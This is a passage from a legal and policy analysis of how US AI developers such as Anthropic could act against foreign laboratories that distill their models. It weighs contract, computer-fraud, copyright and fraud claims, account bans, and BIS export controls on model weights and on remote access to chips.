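If the laboratory paid that price, Anthropic's real loss is the business that the rival model later takes from it. Anthropic would have to prove with reasonable certainty how much of that business the rival won because of Claude's answers, and the laboratory would attribute its success to its own engineers. Hulse, Newby and colleagues, in *DeepSeek, Model Distillation, and the Future of AI IP Protection*, think that unauthorised distillation is probably a breach but leave open whether the remedies would be sufficient.

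A company can set the damages for a breach in advance. In 2024, X, Elon Musk's social media company, put into its terms a charge of $15,000 per million posts for anyone who breaks the terms by collecting more than a million posts in a day. At that rate, the laboratory would owe $150,000 for 10 million answers, which is less than the answers themselves would cost. Anthropic could set a much higher rate, but California courts refuse to enforce one that was unreasonable when the parties agreed to it.

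A court order could be more useful than damages. In 2022 a judge found that hiQ Labs, a data company that scraped LinkedIn users' profiles, had broken LinkedIn's terms, partly through contractors who used fake accounts. hiQ then accepted a $500,000 judgment and an order to destroy the data, code and algorithms it had built from the profiles, although the dispute is better known as a victory for scrapers. A similar order against the Shanghai laboratory would cover the distilled model, but it would do little good if the laboratory had already published the weights.

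Contract claims have one practical advantage against companies with money in Hong Kong. Developers' terms usually name the courts of California, so a company that agreed to the terms has accepted those courts' authority, which is one of the grounds on which Hong Kong will enforce their judgments. This advantage is lost if the company got access through a reseller and only the reseller agreed to the terms.

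### Whether the clause is enforceable

The laboratory could argue that a ban on competing products is illegal. California law voids contracts that restrain anyone from engaging in a lawful business, but in *Ixchel v. Biogen* (2020) the state's supreme court held that judges should ask whether such a restraint between businesses is reasonable. Henderson and Lemley note that courts are more suspicious of a company that sells to rivals on condition that they don't compete than of one that refuses to sell to them. Anthropic can reply that a rival may build any model it likes from other data.

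The more serious defence is that federal copyright law displaces the clause. Congress decided what people may copy freely, and in at least some circumstances states can't use contract law to restrict that copying. In *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), X sued a company that had scraped public posts and sold them. X didn't own the copyright in the posts, so it relied on its terms of use. Judge William Alsup dismissed the claims over scraping and selling, and wrote that X was trying to create "its own private copyright system".

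This reasoning is awkward for AI developers, who also want to control text they don't own. But the cases differ in ways that favour Anthropic. Anyone could see the posts that Bright Data took, while Claude produces an answer only for the customer who asked. Alsup was worried about standard terms imposed on hundreds of millions of people, and said he was not concerned with a negotiated contract between two sophisticated parties. A large API customer is somewhere between the two. Anthropic also lets customers copy and publish an answer, as long as they don't use it to build a competitor.

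Appeals courts disagree about whether copyright law overrides contract terms that restrict copying. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), the court in Chicago enforced a software licence that restricted the use of telephone listings, which copyright didn't protect. In 2022 the court in New York threw out a claim by the lyrics website Genius that Google had breached the site's terms by copying its transcriptions. *When Does Distilling GPT Become Theft?*, by legallayer, relies on *ProCD* and on *Bowers v. Baystate* (2003), which upheld a contractual ban on reverse engineering, to argue that a copier who knowingly breaks an accepted term should lose. That is probably the better view when a customer accepted the terms directly and lied to get the account, but it doesn't cover someone who found the answers elsewhere.

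Anthropic would also have to explain its past arguments. When Reddit sued it in 2025 for scraping users' posts in breach of Reddit's terms, Anthropic argued that copyright law displaced Reddit's claims.

### Bans

A developer can close an account without going to court. In January 2026 Anthropic cut off staff at Musk's company xAI who had been using Claude through Cursor, a code editor, according to TBPN Digest's *xAI staff were using Anthropic's Claude via Cursor* (2026). Anthropic didn't have to prove damages or show that xAI had distilled anything.

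Regional blocks work the same way. OpenAI began blocking API traffic from China in July 2024. In September 2025 Anthropic extended its own ban to any company more than half owned by firms from unsupported countries, wherever the company is based, so a Chinese firm's majority-owned subsidiary in Singapore is no longer allowed to use its services.

Banning a laboratory's account costs little and takes effect immediately, but the laboratory can open another the same day. If it does, the ban becomes useful as evidence.

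### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

Congress passed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in 1986 to punish hackers. For years, some prosecutors and companies read it to cover anyone who used a computer in a way its owner had forbidden. The Supreme Court rejected that reading in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had taken money to look up a licence plate in a police database that he was allowed to use, but not for that purpose. The court held that people exceed their authorised access only if they enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them.

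A customer with a valid account who uses Claude's answers to train a rival model is in Van Buren's position. The customer may have broken a contract but hasn't entered a part of the computer system that was off limits to them.

In the LinkedIn case, the Ninth Circuit decided in 2022 that scraping a public web page is probably not unauthorised access, because access to the page isn't restricted. This doesn't protect the Shanghai laboratory, because Claude's API requires an account. The laboratory would argue that Anthropic gave access to all 10,000 of its accounts. Anthropic would argue that the accounts were in the names of people who didn't exist, and that it would have refused access if the laboratory had given its own name and location.

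The law is unsettled. In *Van Buren*, the Supreme Court did not decide whether a limit on access under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act must be a technical barrier or can be a rule in a contract. LawAI thinks false identities could support a claim, though ordinary violations of the terms generally don't. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, considers it likely that a campaign using thousands of fraudulent accounts to defeat access controls violates the act. Using a proxy to get around a block on Chinese internet addresses looks more like bypassing a technical barrier than giving a false name does.

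Anthropic has a much stronger case once it has told the laboratory to stop. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the start-up Power collected data from Facebook with the permission of individual users. Facebook sent Power a cease-and-desist letter and blocked its IP address, but Power switched to other addresses and continued. The Ninth Circuit held that Power had acted without authorisation once it received the letter. The court added that breaking the terms of use would not have been enough by itself.

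If Anthropic closed the laboratory's first 1,000 accounts and wrote to the laboratory's headquarters forbidding all further use of Claude, and the laboratory then opened 9,000 more, opening each new account would be much closer to Power's conduct than to Van Buren's. If the laboratory also used software that automatically changes route after every block, which the NSA, CISA and FBI describe, that would be further evidence that it understood it was unwelcome.

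The letter matters because telling "John Smith" that his account is closed doesn't clearly ban the company behind him. But Anthropic has to know who that company is to write the letter. If an agency privately told Anthropic which laboratory was behind the accounts, Anthropic could send a letter with legal consequences. The agencies' public advice can't make that possible.

The Justice Department takes a similar approach. Under a 2022 policy, its prosecutors should not charge people merely for breaking a website's terms, for instance by using a pseudonym on a social network that bans them. Someone who continues after a clear written demand to stop is a more suitable defendant under the policy. Obtaining information without authorisation is a misdemeanour in the simplest case, but it carries up to five years in prison if done for commercial advantage, as distillation normally would be.

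Civil damages under the act tend to be small. "Loss" means mainly the cost of investigating the intrusion and repairing the damage, plus revenue lost because a service was interrupted. It doesn't include revenue lost when customers leave for a better or cheaper rival. Facebook won less than $80,000 from Power. In 2024 a Delaware jury found that Booking.com had violated the act by getting another company to collect fares from Ryanair's website, but the judge overturned the verdict the next year because Ryanair hadn't proved even $5,000 in qualifying losses. Anthropic, whose engineers have spent months tracing accounts, should pass that threshold easily if it keeps a record of their time. An order to stay away from its systems would be more useful to it than damages.

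### False names, stolen cards and stolen keys

Some conduct around distillation is criminal even if distillation itself is lawful. A laboratory that pays for Claude with a stolen credit card commits fraud, whatever it does with the answers. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) lists stolen cards, illegally obtained API keys and fraudulent accounts among the methods in Anthropic's latest accusations.

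Several federal crimes could apply:

- Using stolen card numbers or account codes to obtain at least $1,000 worth of anything in a year carries up to 10 years in prison. The definition covers codes that give access to an account and can be used to obtain services, so it very likely includes API keys.
- Using a real person's identity in certain other crimes, wire fraud among them, adds a mandatory two years. The offender has to know that the person is real, so an invented name doesn't count. A laboratory that passed an identity check with a passport bought from a villager would be in more danger than one that made up John Smith.
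- Wire fraud carries up to 20 years.

A stolen key also makes the computer access claim simpler, since nobody authorised the thief to use it.

The difficult case is a laboratory that lies about who it is but pays in full with its own money. It would argue that Anthropic lost only control over who its customers are. In *Ciminelli v. United States* (2023), the Supreme Court held that depriving someone of information they need to make a decision is not property fraud. Prosecutors would reply that Anthropic gave up computing time, which it sells at a published price. They could also cite *Kousisis v. United States* (2025), in which contractors lied to win bridge repair work. The court upheld their convictions without proof that they meant to cause a financial loss. Those contractors obtained money, however, and nobody seems to have tested whether a chatbot's answers, paid for in full, count as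 property under the statute.

Resellers complicate these cases too. If the reseller stole the cards, prosecutors would have to prove that the laboratory knew about the theft or deliberately avoided finding out. The laboratory's purchasing manager should have questioned the reseller's low price, but stolen cards are not the only possible explanation for it.

Anthropic could bring its own fraud claim under California law, which allows punitive damages for fraud but not for breach of contract. It would have to show that it relied on the laboratory's lie. The laboratory might answer that a company that lets anyone with an email address open an account hardly relies on what users tell it. Identity checks would strengthen Anthropic's position on this point, and the September advisory's call for better detection may encourage them.

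In December 2024 Microsoft sued a group that had used stolen API keys to reach OpenAI's models on Microsoft's cloud and sold access to others, who generated harmful images. Its claims included computer fraud and circumvention, and a federal court in Virginia let it seize a website the group relied on. Microsoft didn't have to prove anything about distillation, and it could act against a website within the court's reach before it had identified everyone involved.

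### Nobody owns the answers

Copyright would give a developer far stronger remedies than contract law. It binds people who never agreed to a contract, so it would still apply if the copier got access through a reseller. An owner who registers in time can also collect up to $150,000 for each wilfully infringed work. But American copyright protects only what a human created. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a federal appeals court refused copyright to a picture whose owner listed a computer system as its sole author. As rokosbas points out in *AI's Copyright Boomerang*, the U.S. Copyright Office had concluded in January 2025 that AI outputs generally lack the human contribution that copyright requires.

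When Claude writes a function in reply to a prompt, no Anthropic employee chooses the words. In this case, the person who wrote the prompt works for the Shanghai laboratory. That person may own the copyright in the prompt, and in their edits to the answer if they edit it heavily.

Even if copyright protected a model's answers, the developer might not own them. Henderson and Lemley note that several developers assign any rights in the output to the user while forbidding the user to compete with them. A company that has given away its rights in an answer can't sue the recipient for copying it. Henderson and Lemley also doubt that copyright covers a model's weights, because an automatic training process sets their values. If they are right, copyright might not protect even a stolen weights file, and the owner would depend on trade secret law.

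A few parts of a model's answers may have human authors. An answer might repeat a passage from a novel, or from examples that Anthropic's employees wrote for training. If the passage came from a novel, the novelist would have the copyright claim.

### The ROSS ruling

On 29 September 2026 the federal appeals court in Philadelphia decided a case about a practice similar to distillation, except that the training material came from people rather than a model. ROSS Intelligence wanted to compete with Westlaw, a database of court decisions. Westlaw's editors write headnotes, which are short summaries of the points of law in each decision, and link each headnote to the passage it summarises.

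ROSS hired a contractor, LegalEase, to produce about 25,000 training memos. Each contained a legal question and four to six passages from court decisions, graded from "great" to "irrelevant". The writers used thousands of Westlaw headnotes to frame the questions, and the passages they graded "great" were usually the ones Westlaw's editors had linked to those headnotes. ROSS therefore trained its search engine on questions and answers drawn largely from the editors' work.

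In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) held for the court that Westlaw's headnotes had enough of a "creative spark" for copyright and that ROSS's use was not fair. Fair use permits some copying without permission, for example for criticism or teaching. ROSS's defence was weak because it had used the headnotes for a very similar purpose and hoped to replace Westlaw. The ruling covers 2,243 headnotes that the trial judge had compared with the memos one by one.

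A distiller also trains on someone else's answers to build a substitute, so much of this reasoning would help Anthropic. But Anthropic would lose before a court reached fair use, because its model's answers have no human author, unlike the material Thomson Reuters's editors wrote. In *Stealing the mind of a machine*, Karim (2026) asks whether distillation is theft or "just learning" if nobody owns the outputs.

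Writing for the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, Madigan (2026) argues in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* that the ruling is a greater danger to AI developers as defendants. But Authors Alliance contends in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) that the court misapplied the merger doctrine, under which nobody can own the wording of an idea that can be expressed in only a few ways. A headnote that closely follows a judge's own sentence illustrates the problem.

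The court noted that ROSS's system was not generative, because it returned passages from existing decisions rather than writing new text. Lawyers expect parties in the pending generative AI cases to test almost immediately how far the reasoning extends, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. The decision doesn't bind courts in California, where many of those cases are.

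### Getting around technical protection

The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 forbids people to bypass a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work. Damages run from $200 to $2,500 for each act. If a court treated each of the laboratory's 10,000 false accounts as one act, the minimum would be

10,000 × $200 = $2 million

and the maximum $25 million, with no need to prove a loss. No other civil claim offers the developer so much for so little evidence of harm.

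The laboratory's defence is that the accounts gave it access to answers, which aren't copyrighted works. Anthropic could point to its own software, which people wrote, but the laboratory never saw the code. In *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010), the Ninth Circuit applied the rule to a program that helped players of *World of Warcraft* cheat, because the game's security system controlled access to the live game world, which Blizzard's designers had created. Claude's side of a conversation has no comparable human designer, so the claim would probably fail for the same reason as an ordinary copyright infringement claim.

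YouTube creators are using the same act against AI companies. Law360's *YouTube Creators Say Amazon, OpenAI, Apple Scrape For AI* reports that they accuse the three companies of bypassing YouTube's protections to collect videos for training. The videos have human authors, so the creators don't face this obstacle.

### The companies' own training data

When Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distillation in February, Musk accused Anthropic of hypocrisy and data theft, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic Vs Musk*. Musk is a poor judge of the matter, since his sworn testimony about distillation makes it harder, in rokosbas's view, to present the practice as something only adversaries do. In late August, units of Sony Music and Warner Music sued Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, alleging one of the largest "ongoing thefts of intellectual property in history" (Axios'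 *Sony, Warner sue Anthropic, alleging "blatant theft" of intellectual property* (2026)).

A plaintiff's hypocrisy is not a general defence in court. Judges can refuse an injunction to a plaintiff with "unclean hands", but only if the misconduct relates directly to the claim. Any misconduct by Anthropic over song lyrics was not against the Shanghai laboratory.

AI companies usually answer the charge by saying that a distiller accepted a contract and lied to get access, and that training on copyrighted work is fair use because a model studies the material and learns to create something new. Claims Journal's *Thomson Reuters Wins AI Copyright ‘Fair Use’ Ruling Against One-Time Competitor* (2025) describes the fair use argument.

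Developers' argument that training is fair use is a problem for them when they sue over distillation. If a model may learn from a protected novel without permission, it is hard to see why another model may not learn from an unprotected chatbot answer. If a developer claimed copyright in its chatbot's answers, lawyers for novelists suing it could quote that claim against it. This is another reason to expect developers to avoid copyright claims.

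AI companies have a better argument from contract and deception, but it is less clear-cut than they would like, because many websites they scraped also had terms forbidding scraping. YouTube's terms prohibit scraping and bulk extraction, as the creators point out. The companies can fairly say that a notice on a public page differs from terms a customer accepts when opening an account, and courts often agree. To rely on that difference, they have to complain that distillers used false names and evaded bans, not that a model learned from someone else's work.

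### Why nobody has sued

No American AI developer appears to have sued over distillation as of early December 2026. Henderson and Lemley found in 2024 that developers had enforced their terms only by suspending accounts. That still seems to be true, though accusations have grown much louder in the two years since.

The closest contract case is over a database of court decisions that Fastcase, a legal publisher, licensed to Alexi, a company that prepared legal research. Fastcase alleges that Alexi breached the licence by using the database to train and run a competing AI product (Proskauer, 2025). Alexi denied any wrongdoing. Fastcase has a signed agreement with a company it can identify, whereas an AI developer's biggest problems would be identifying who distilled its model and proving that they had agreed to its terms.

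Developers have understandable reasons not to sue. Banning a customer costs almost nothing compared with a lawsuit, and the damages a developer could prove are small compared with the value of a leading model. A defendant that appeared in court could also demand documents about how the developer monitors its customers and perhaps how it trained its own models.

Developers can also lose claims by waiting. A civil claim under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act must begin within two years of the act or of discovering the damage. Two years from DeepSeek's alleged copying in late 2024 is ending now, so a developer would have to rely on the date of discovery. California allows four years to sue for breach of a written contract.

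A developer that sued and lost could also weaken the government's position, because NSTM-4's objection to "unauthorized" distillation relies on the developers' terms. If a court held that copyright law displaces the clause against training competing models, officials could still object to the false names and stolen cards, but they would struggle to explain what was wrong with an honest customer training a rival model.

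## Export controls on model weights and computing power

An export control lets the government act before anything is copied, and it doesn't depend on a developer's willingness to sue. It also applies mainly to sellers of American technology, and the government can enforce rules against them much more easily than against a laboratory in Hangzhou. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that controls most commercial exports, wrote a rule for model weights, but no exporter ever had to obey it. In November 2026, BIS repealed that rule and put new limits on computing power.

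### How an export control works

Suppose that a distributor wants to ship 1,000 Nvidia H100s, chips that developers use to train AI models, to a data centre in Malaysia. It starts by classifying the chip. BIS keeps a list of controlled items, each with an export control classification number (ECCN). The number for the most powerful AI chips is 3A090.a, which covers any chip with a "total processing performance" of at least 4,800, along with some less powerful but very dense ones. This score is the chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its score is

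989 × 16 ≈ 15,800,

more than three times the limit.

The distributor then checks the destination. Exporters have needed a licence to send these chips to China since 2022, and since November 2026 they have generally needed one for Malaysia too. The distributor must also consider who will use the chips and for what. Even an ordinary laptop may need a licence if the seller knows that the buyer will use it to design missiles, or if the buyer is on the Entity List, BIS's blacklist of foreign parties. When the distributor applies for a licence, BIS can grant it, refuse it or attach conditions.

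An exporter can be liable even for an honest mistake about the classification or the destination. The civil penalty is more than $370,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is higher. In 2023 the disk-drive maker Seagate agreed to pay $300 million over sales to the Chinese company Huawei, although it said it had believed the sales were legal. Only people who break the rules wilfully can be sent to prison, for up to 20 years.

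Most controls on end use apply only if the exporter has "knowledge" of that use, so a lot depends on what the word means.

### Warnings, letters and "knowledge"

The export regulations define knowledge broadly, to include an awareness that something is highly probable. Officials can infer this awareness if the exporter consciously disregarded the facts or wilfully avoided learning them. If the Malaysian data centre has only one customer, refuses to name it and shares an office with a Chinese developer's subsidiary, the distributor can't protect itself by not asking questions. This standard is much easier to meet than the one in the Twitter case.

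BIS also publishes a list of "red flags" that should make an exporter suspicious. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) reproduces one that BIS added in January 2025 for cloud companies that helped a customer from outside a group of friendly countries train a very large model. The company was supposed to ask whether the customer intended to export the model. The list is guidance, and BIS can't fine anyone merely for ignoring it. But if an exporter saw a red flag and did nothing, that is good evidence of conscious disregard. Official advice therefore has more legal weight in export control cases than in contract or trade secret cases.

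The September advisory would be less useful to BIS than BIS's own red flags. The NSA, CISA and the FBI described who had copied American models, but a chip exporter needs to know which data centre serves which customer. If the agencies had named shell companies through which Moonshot rents chips, a distributor that later sold to one of them would have struggled to deny knowing about the link to Moonshot.

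The regulations also let BIS write directly to a company to inform it that particular sales need a licence. Lawyers call this an "is informed" letter. The letter itself creates the licence requirement, usually with immediate effect and without public comment.

In August 2022 Nvidia received such a notice about sales of its A100 and H100 chips to China, six weeks before BIS published a general rule on them. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it also needed a licence for the H20, a weaker chip it had designed for Chinese customers, and the company took a charge of $4.5 billion. BIS didn't publish either notice, and investors learned of them because Nvidia had to disclose them.

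### The only control written for weights

The Bureau of Industry and Security issued its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, in the last days of the Biden administration. Most of it concerned chips, but it also created an export control classification, ECCN 4E091, for the unpublished weights of any model trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, the scale that California later used to define a frontier model.

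An exporter would have needed a licence to send such weights to any country. Companies based in the United States or 18 friendly countries could have used an exception if they stored the weights securely and kept them out of China. BIS would normally have refused everyone else a licence.

BIS gave several reasons for treating weights so strictly. Someone who has the weights can more easily remove a model's safeguards. A single leak is practically impossible to reverse, because a thief can send copies anywhere. And a rival without the weights would have to train its own model on thousands of advanced chips, which BIS was already trying to keep from China.

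The number of operations is a rough measure of a model's ability, but a developer can work it out before training begins. For a simple network, BIS gave the formula 6*ND*, where *N* is the number of weights and *D* the amount of training data. DeepSeek's V3 uses about 37 billion of its weights for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its basic training took roughly

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations,

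about a thirtieth of the threshold.

BIS exempted all published weights. It also exempted the unpublished weights of any model less capable than the best model with published weights. This second exemption has the same logic and the same weakness as the one in the EU's code of practice.

Under a technical note on distillation, if more than 10 percent of a model's training operations used unpublished data from another model, the developer also had to count the operations used to produce that data. If the other model's weights were secret, the developer had to count the operations used to train it as well. A small model trained heavily on Claude's answers could therefore have counted as a very large one. BIS probably wanted to stop developers from avoiding the control by distilling a big model into a smaller one.

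The note would rarely have applied to the campaigns that worry US officials. Even the alleged Alibaba campaign amounted to only about 0.4 percent of V3's training text, far below the 10 percent threshold. A Chinese developer that published its weights would have been exempt anyway.

Under the rule's security conditions, commercial AI companies would for the first time have faced a federal penalty for ignoring the NSA's recommendations. A company that relied on the exception would have had to ensure that whoever stored the weights followed every best practice in *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, the NSA's 2024 guidance, according to AGORA. It would also have had to limit how fast data could leave through any connection to the weights. These conditions were due to apply from January 2026.

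### The press release that was a rule

Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule. On 13 May, the Commerce Department announced in a press release that it had told its staff not to enforce the rule. Officials called the policy "ill-conceived and counterproductive" and promised to repeal and replace it. The rule, including 4E091, stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations for another 18 months.

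A year later, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, decided in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the press release was itself a rule under the Congressional Review Act. That act requires an agency to send each new rule to both houses of Congress before it takes effect. Congress can then use a fast procedure to cancel the rule, though the president can veto the cancellation.

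GAO reasoned that the press release applied to every company the AI Diffusion Rule covered and suspended duties that were still legally in force. Commerce replied that the announcement only began a longer process and so was not a final action. It relied on the same kind of test that had blocked the Juggalos' lawsuit. GAO answered that this test decides when a private party may sue, not when Congress may review an agency's action. GAO agreed with Commerce only that the planned repeal wasn't final yet.

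This was only a formal victory for Congress, because GAO can't force Commerce to submit anything and courts generally refuse to enforce the Congressional Review Act. Still, GAO judged the document by its practical effect, not its title. It had earlier treated Federal Reserve letters setting out expectations for banks as rules too. The September advisory is less likely to count as a rule, because the NSA doesn't have the authority over AI developers that the Federal Reserve has over banks.

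The press release also created confusion about an older control. Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to sell advanced chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary anywhere in the world. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* explains that the AI Diffusion Rule had moved this requirement for the most powerful chips to another part of the regulations. When BIS stopped enforcing the new rule, it was unclear whether the old requirement still applied. Quartz (2026), citing Reuters, reported that Chinese AI companies may have used subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips without a licence.

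BIS responded on 31 May 2026 with guidance that the 2023 requirement still applied. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) attributes the guidance to confusion in the industry, and Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026) describes the requirement as fully in force despite the press release. Both the press release and the guidance were informal documents, and an exporter that had relied on the first for a year could have been breaking the law without knowing it until the second was issued.

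### What still covers weights

BIS formally removed 4E091 on 19 November 2026, and the control list now has no entry written for model weights. The unpublished weights of Claude or GPT are still subject to the export regulations in general. But without an entry of their own they most likely belong in a residual category called EAR99, together with most consumer goods, and exporters can send such items to most of the world freely. They still need a licence to send them to:

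- heavily sanctioned countries such as Iran, North Korea and Cuba;
- most parties on the Entity List;
- Chinese military intelligence, or anyone the exporter knows will use them for missiles or for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

BIS could probably also send a letter requiring a licence for a particular transfer if it saw a serious risk of military use. A model built specifically for a weapon would fall under the State Department's stricter rules on arms exports.

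These controls don't normally stop a developer from sending its weights to a foreign data centre, which is how most legal exports of weights happen. If OpenAI wants to run its models in India or Abu Dhabi, it doesn't need a licence for the weights. BIS can still set security conditions when it licenses the chips for such a data centre.

The repeal also affects theft cases. Suppose an engineer secretly sends a leading model's weights from San Francisco to an ordinary company in Shanghai. Under 4E091, this would have been an unlicensed export. To convict the engineer, prosecutors would have had to prove that the engineer knew it was illegal, but not that the weights were a trade secret or that the Chinese government would benefit. Today it probably isn't an export offence unless the recipient is on a list or plans a forbidden use. The engineer would still have committed theft of trade secrets,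 which remains the government's main charge, but the government has given up a simpler charge that BIS never tried to use.

In its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) agreed to consider sales of chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China case by case. According to the law firm Fenwick, one condition is that the buyer and its cloud customers won't pass weights trained on the chips to users that BIS doesn't know about. This restricts what a Chinese company does with a model it trained itself, but it doesn't protect weights stolen from OpenAI.

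### Why an answer isn't an export

A distiller receives a model's answers, not its weights, so even a strict control on weights wouldn't stop distillation. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) describes BIS's long-held position that a company doesn't export its software by running it on an American server for foreign customers, as long as they can't download the software and don't receive any code, licence key or controlled technology. This position fits a model API well, since the customer gets only text.

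The text a model produces could be a controlled export if it contained, say, detailed instructions for making a missile part. A proof or a debugged Python function isn't on the control list, even if a customer buys 28 million such outputs.

BIS also deliberately chose not to restrict APIs. In the AI Diffusion Rule, it wrote that people around the world would still be able to use the most advanced models through an API, "for which this rule imposes no new restrictions". It wanted foreign hospitals, programmers and scientists to benefit from American models without getting the weights. Distillation relies on this kind of access, but in January 2025 BIS was worried about stolen weights and smuggled chips.

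One narrow rule applies even when nothing is exported. American companies and citizens need a licence to provide services that they know will support Chinese military intelligence, and BIS can notify them by letter that a particular service does so. A developer that knowingly sold API access to a Chinese army intelligence unit without a licence would risk serious penalties. Moonshot and MiniMax are commercial companies and don't obviously fall into that category.

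BIS could try to treat a model's answers as exports. A distiller that lied about its location would then be evading a federal control as well as breaking a contract, and a reseller that suspected the lie would risk prosecution. But the agency would have to define which answers the rule covered. Including ordinary text would burden millions of foreign customers and raise free speech objections. If the rule covered only answers bought to train a competing model, it would depend on the customer's intention, which the developer can't see when the request arrives.

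### The November rule

BIS used to treat rented computing power much as it treated hosted software. According to Wiley, BIS concluded in advisory opinions from 2009 and 2014 that providing computing power through the cloud wasn't subject to export controls. A Chinese developer that couldn't buy H100s for a data centre in Beijing could therefore rent them in Malaysia.

BIS announced an interim final rule against this practice on 15 November 2026, and it took effect on 19 November. The agency didn't declare that renting out a chip is an export. It attached the new requirement to the chip's journey to the data centre. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China, or to companies whose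 ultimate parent is based there. (Macau and other places under an American arms embargo count in the same way.)

"Significant" means a total processing performance of more than 12,000,000. For H100s, the threshold is

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips.

Nvidia's newer B200 scores about 36,000, so roughly 330 of these chips reach the threshold. A large AI data centre has tens of thousands of chips, so even a small share of its capacity can exceed the threshold.

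An operator can't avoid the limit by splitting a Chinese customer's work among several buildings that it runs as one system, because BIS counts "linked data centres" together. The limit also applies to chips that are already abroad. If a Malaysian company bought 2,000 H100s for local banks and later wants to rent them to MiniMax, the change of use can require a licence. Morrison Foerster expects the threshold and the method of counting linked sites to be major subjects of comment.

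Data centres that already provided this much computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence to continue. Otherwise they may "face future export restrictions". This is an odd threat for a binding regulation. BIS seems to have been unsure whether it could punish operators for services that were legal when they began, and to have relied instead on their need for more chips. BIS also asserted in the rule that some earlier arrangements had been illegal, which Morrison Foerster calls contestable.

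The public can comment until 19 January 2027, two months after the rule took effect.

Another part of the rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because officials think buyers there are more likely to pass chips on to China. Companies based in the United States can qualify for an exclusion, subject to reporting. Without that exclusion, the distributor sending 1,000 H100s to Malaysia now needs a licence even if all the data centre's customers are Malaysian.

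The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written and directed the rule. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, who had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". This may explain some of the unclear passages, but it probably doesn't weaken the rule, because BIS issued it under powers that Congress gave the Commerce Department in 2018.

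The most obvious remaining gap is in the United States. The new control applies to exports and to transfers within or between foreign countries, so it doesn't require a licence for a chip that goes from a warehouse in Texas to a data centre in Virginia, whoever rents it afterwards. Many American cloud companies would refuse Chinese customers, but the rule doesn't require them to.

### Limiting chips to fight distillation

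A Chinese developer's record of copying makes no difference to whether the November rule applies. A company that has never sent Claude a single prompt faces the same limit as Moonshot. One that runs 10,000 false accounts isn't affected if it trains its models on chips made by Huawei. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, quotes the purpose that officials gave in the rule, which was to "undermine the ability of companies headquartered in countries of concern" to train advanced models on American chips. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for artificial intelligence, so the rule speaks of "advanced SI models".)

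Supporters of export controls can reasonably reply, as Anthropic did in February, that distillation isn't much use without chips. A developer needs chips to train the model that Claude's answers will improve, and then to run it for customers.

Chips are also much easier to control than a model's answers. They are physical objects, a few companies design nearly all the good ones, and the data centres that buy them want to keep buying. BIS needs to prove only that a data centre served a Chinese company above the threshold and that the exporter knew. It doesn't have to identify who was behind an account under a false name, show that a secret was involved or collect a judgment in China. For a government that wants to slow down Chinese AI in general, chip controls are a far better tool than contract or trade secret law.

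It is much less effective against distillation in particular, because training on another model's answers takes so little computing power. Take the 57.6 billion tokens from the alleged Alibaba campaign again and use them to train a model like V3, with the same formula as before:

6 × 37 billion × 57.6 billion ≈ 1.3 × 10²² operations

A cluster of 760 H100s that runs at 40 percent of its peak speed, a fairly normal rate for a big training run, performs

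760 × 989 trillion × 0.4 ≈ 3.0 × 10¹⁷ operations per second.

It would need about 43,000 seconds, or 12 hours. A careful developer would go through the data more than once and run many experiments, and the variant in which the teacher scores the student's attempts needs much more computation. But even 20 times as much work would take only ten days on a cluster just within the limit.

The threshold looks better chosen for training from scratch. The same cluster would need more than ten years to reach 10²⁶ operations. It could repeat the official training run of DeepSeek's original V3, which took 2,788,000 chip-hours on chips of about the same speed, in

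2,788,000 ÷ 760 ≈ 3,670 hours,

or five months. So the rule leaves room for a Chinese company to make a model that was impressive at the end of 2024 and to polish it with answers from a much newer American one. It makes it considerably harder to train a competitive model at the end of 2026, at least on rented American chips.

Export controls on chips may make distillation, which is copying a model by training on its answers, more attractive. Generating training data and testing ideas that may fail takes many chips, so a developer with few of them can save much of that work by buying answers from a developer that has already done it. Chinese companies would surely use distillation even without the controls because it is cheap, but limiting their access to chips will probably increase demand for Claude's answers.

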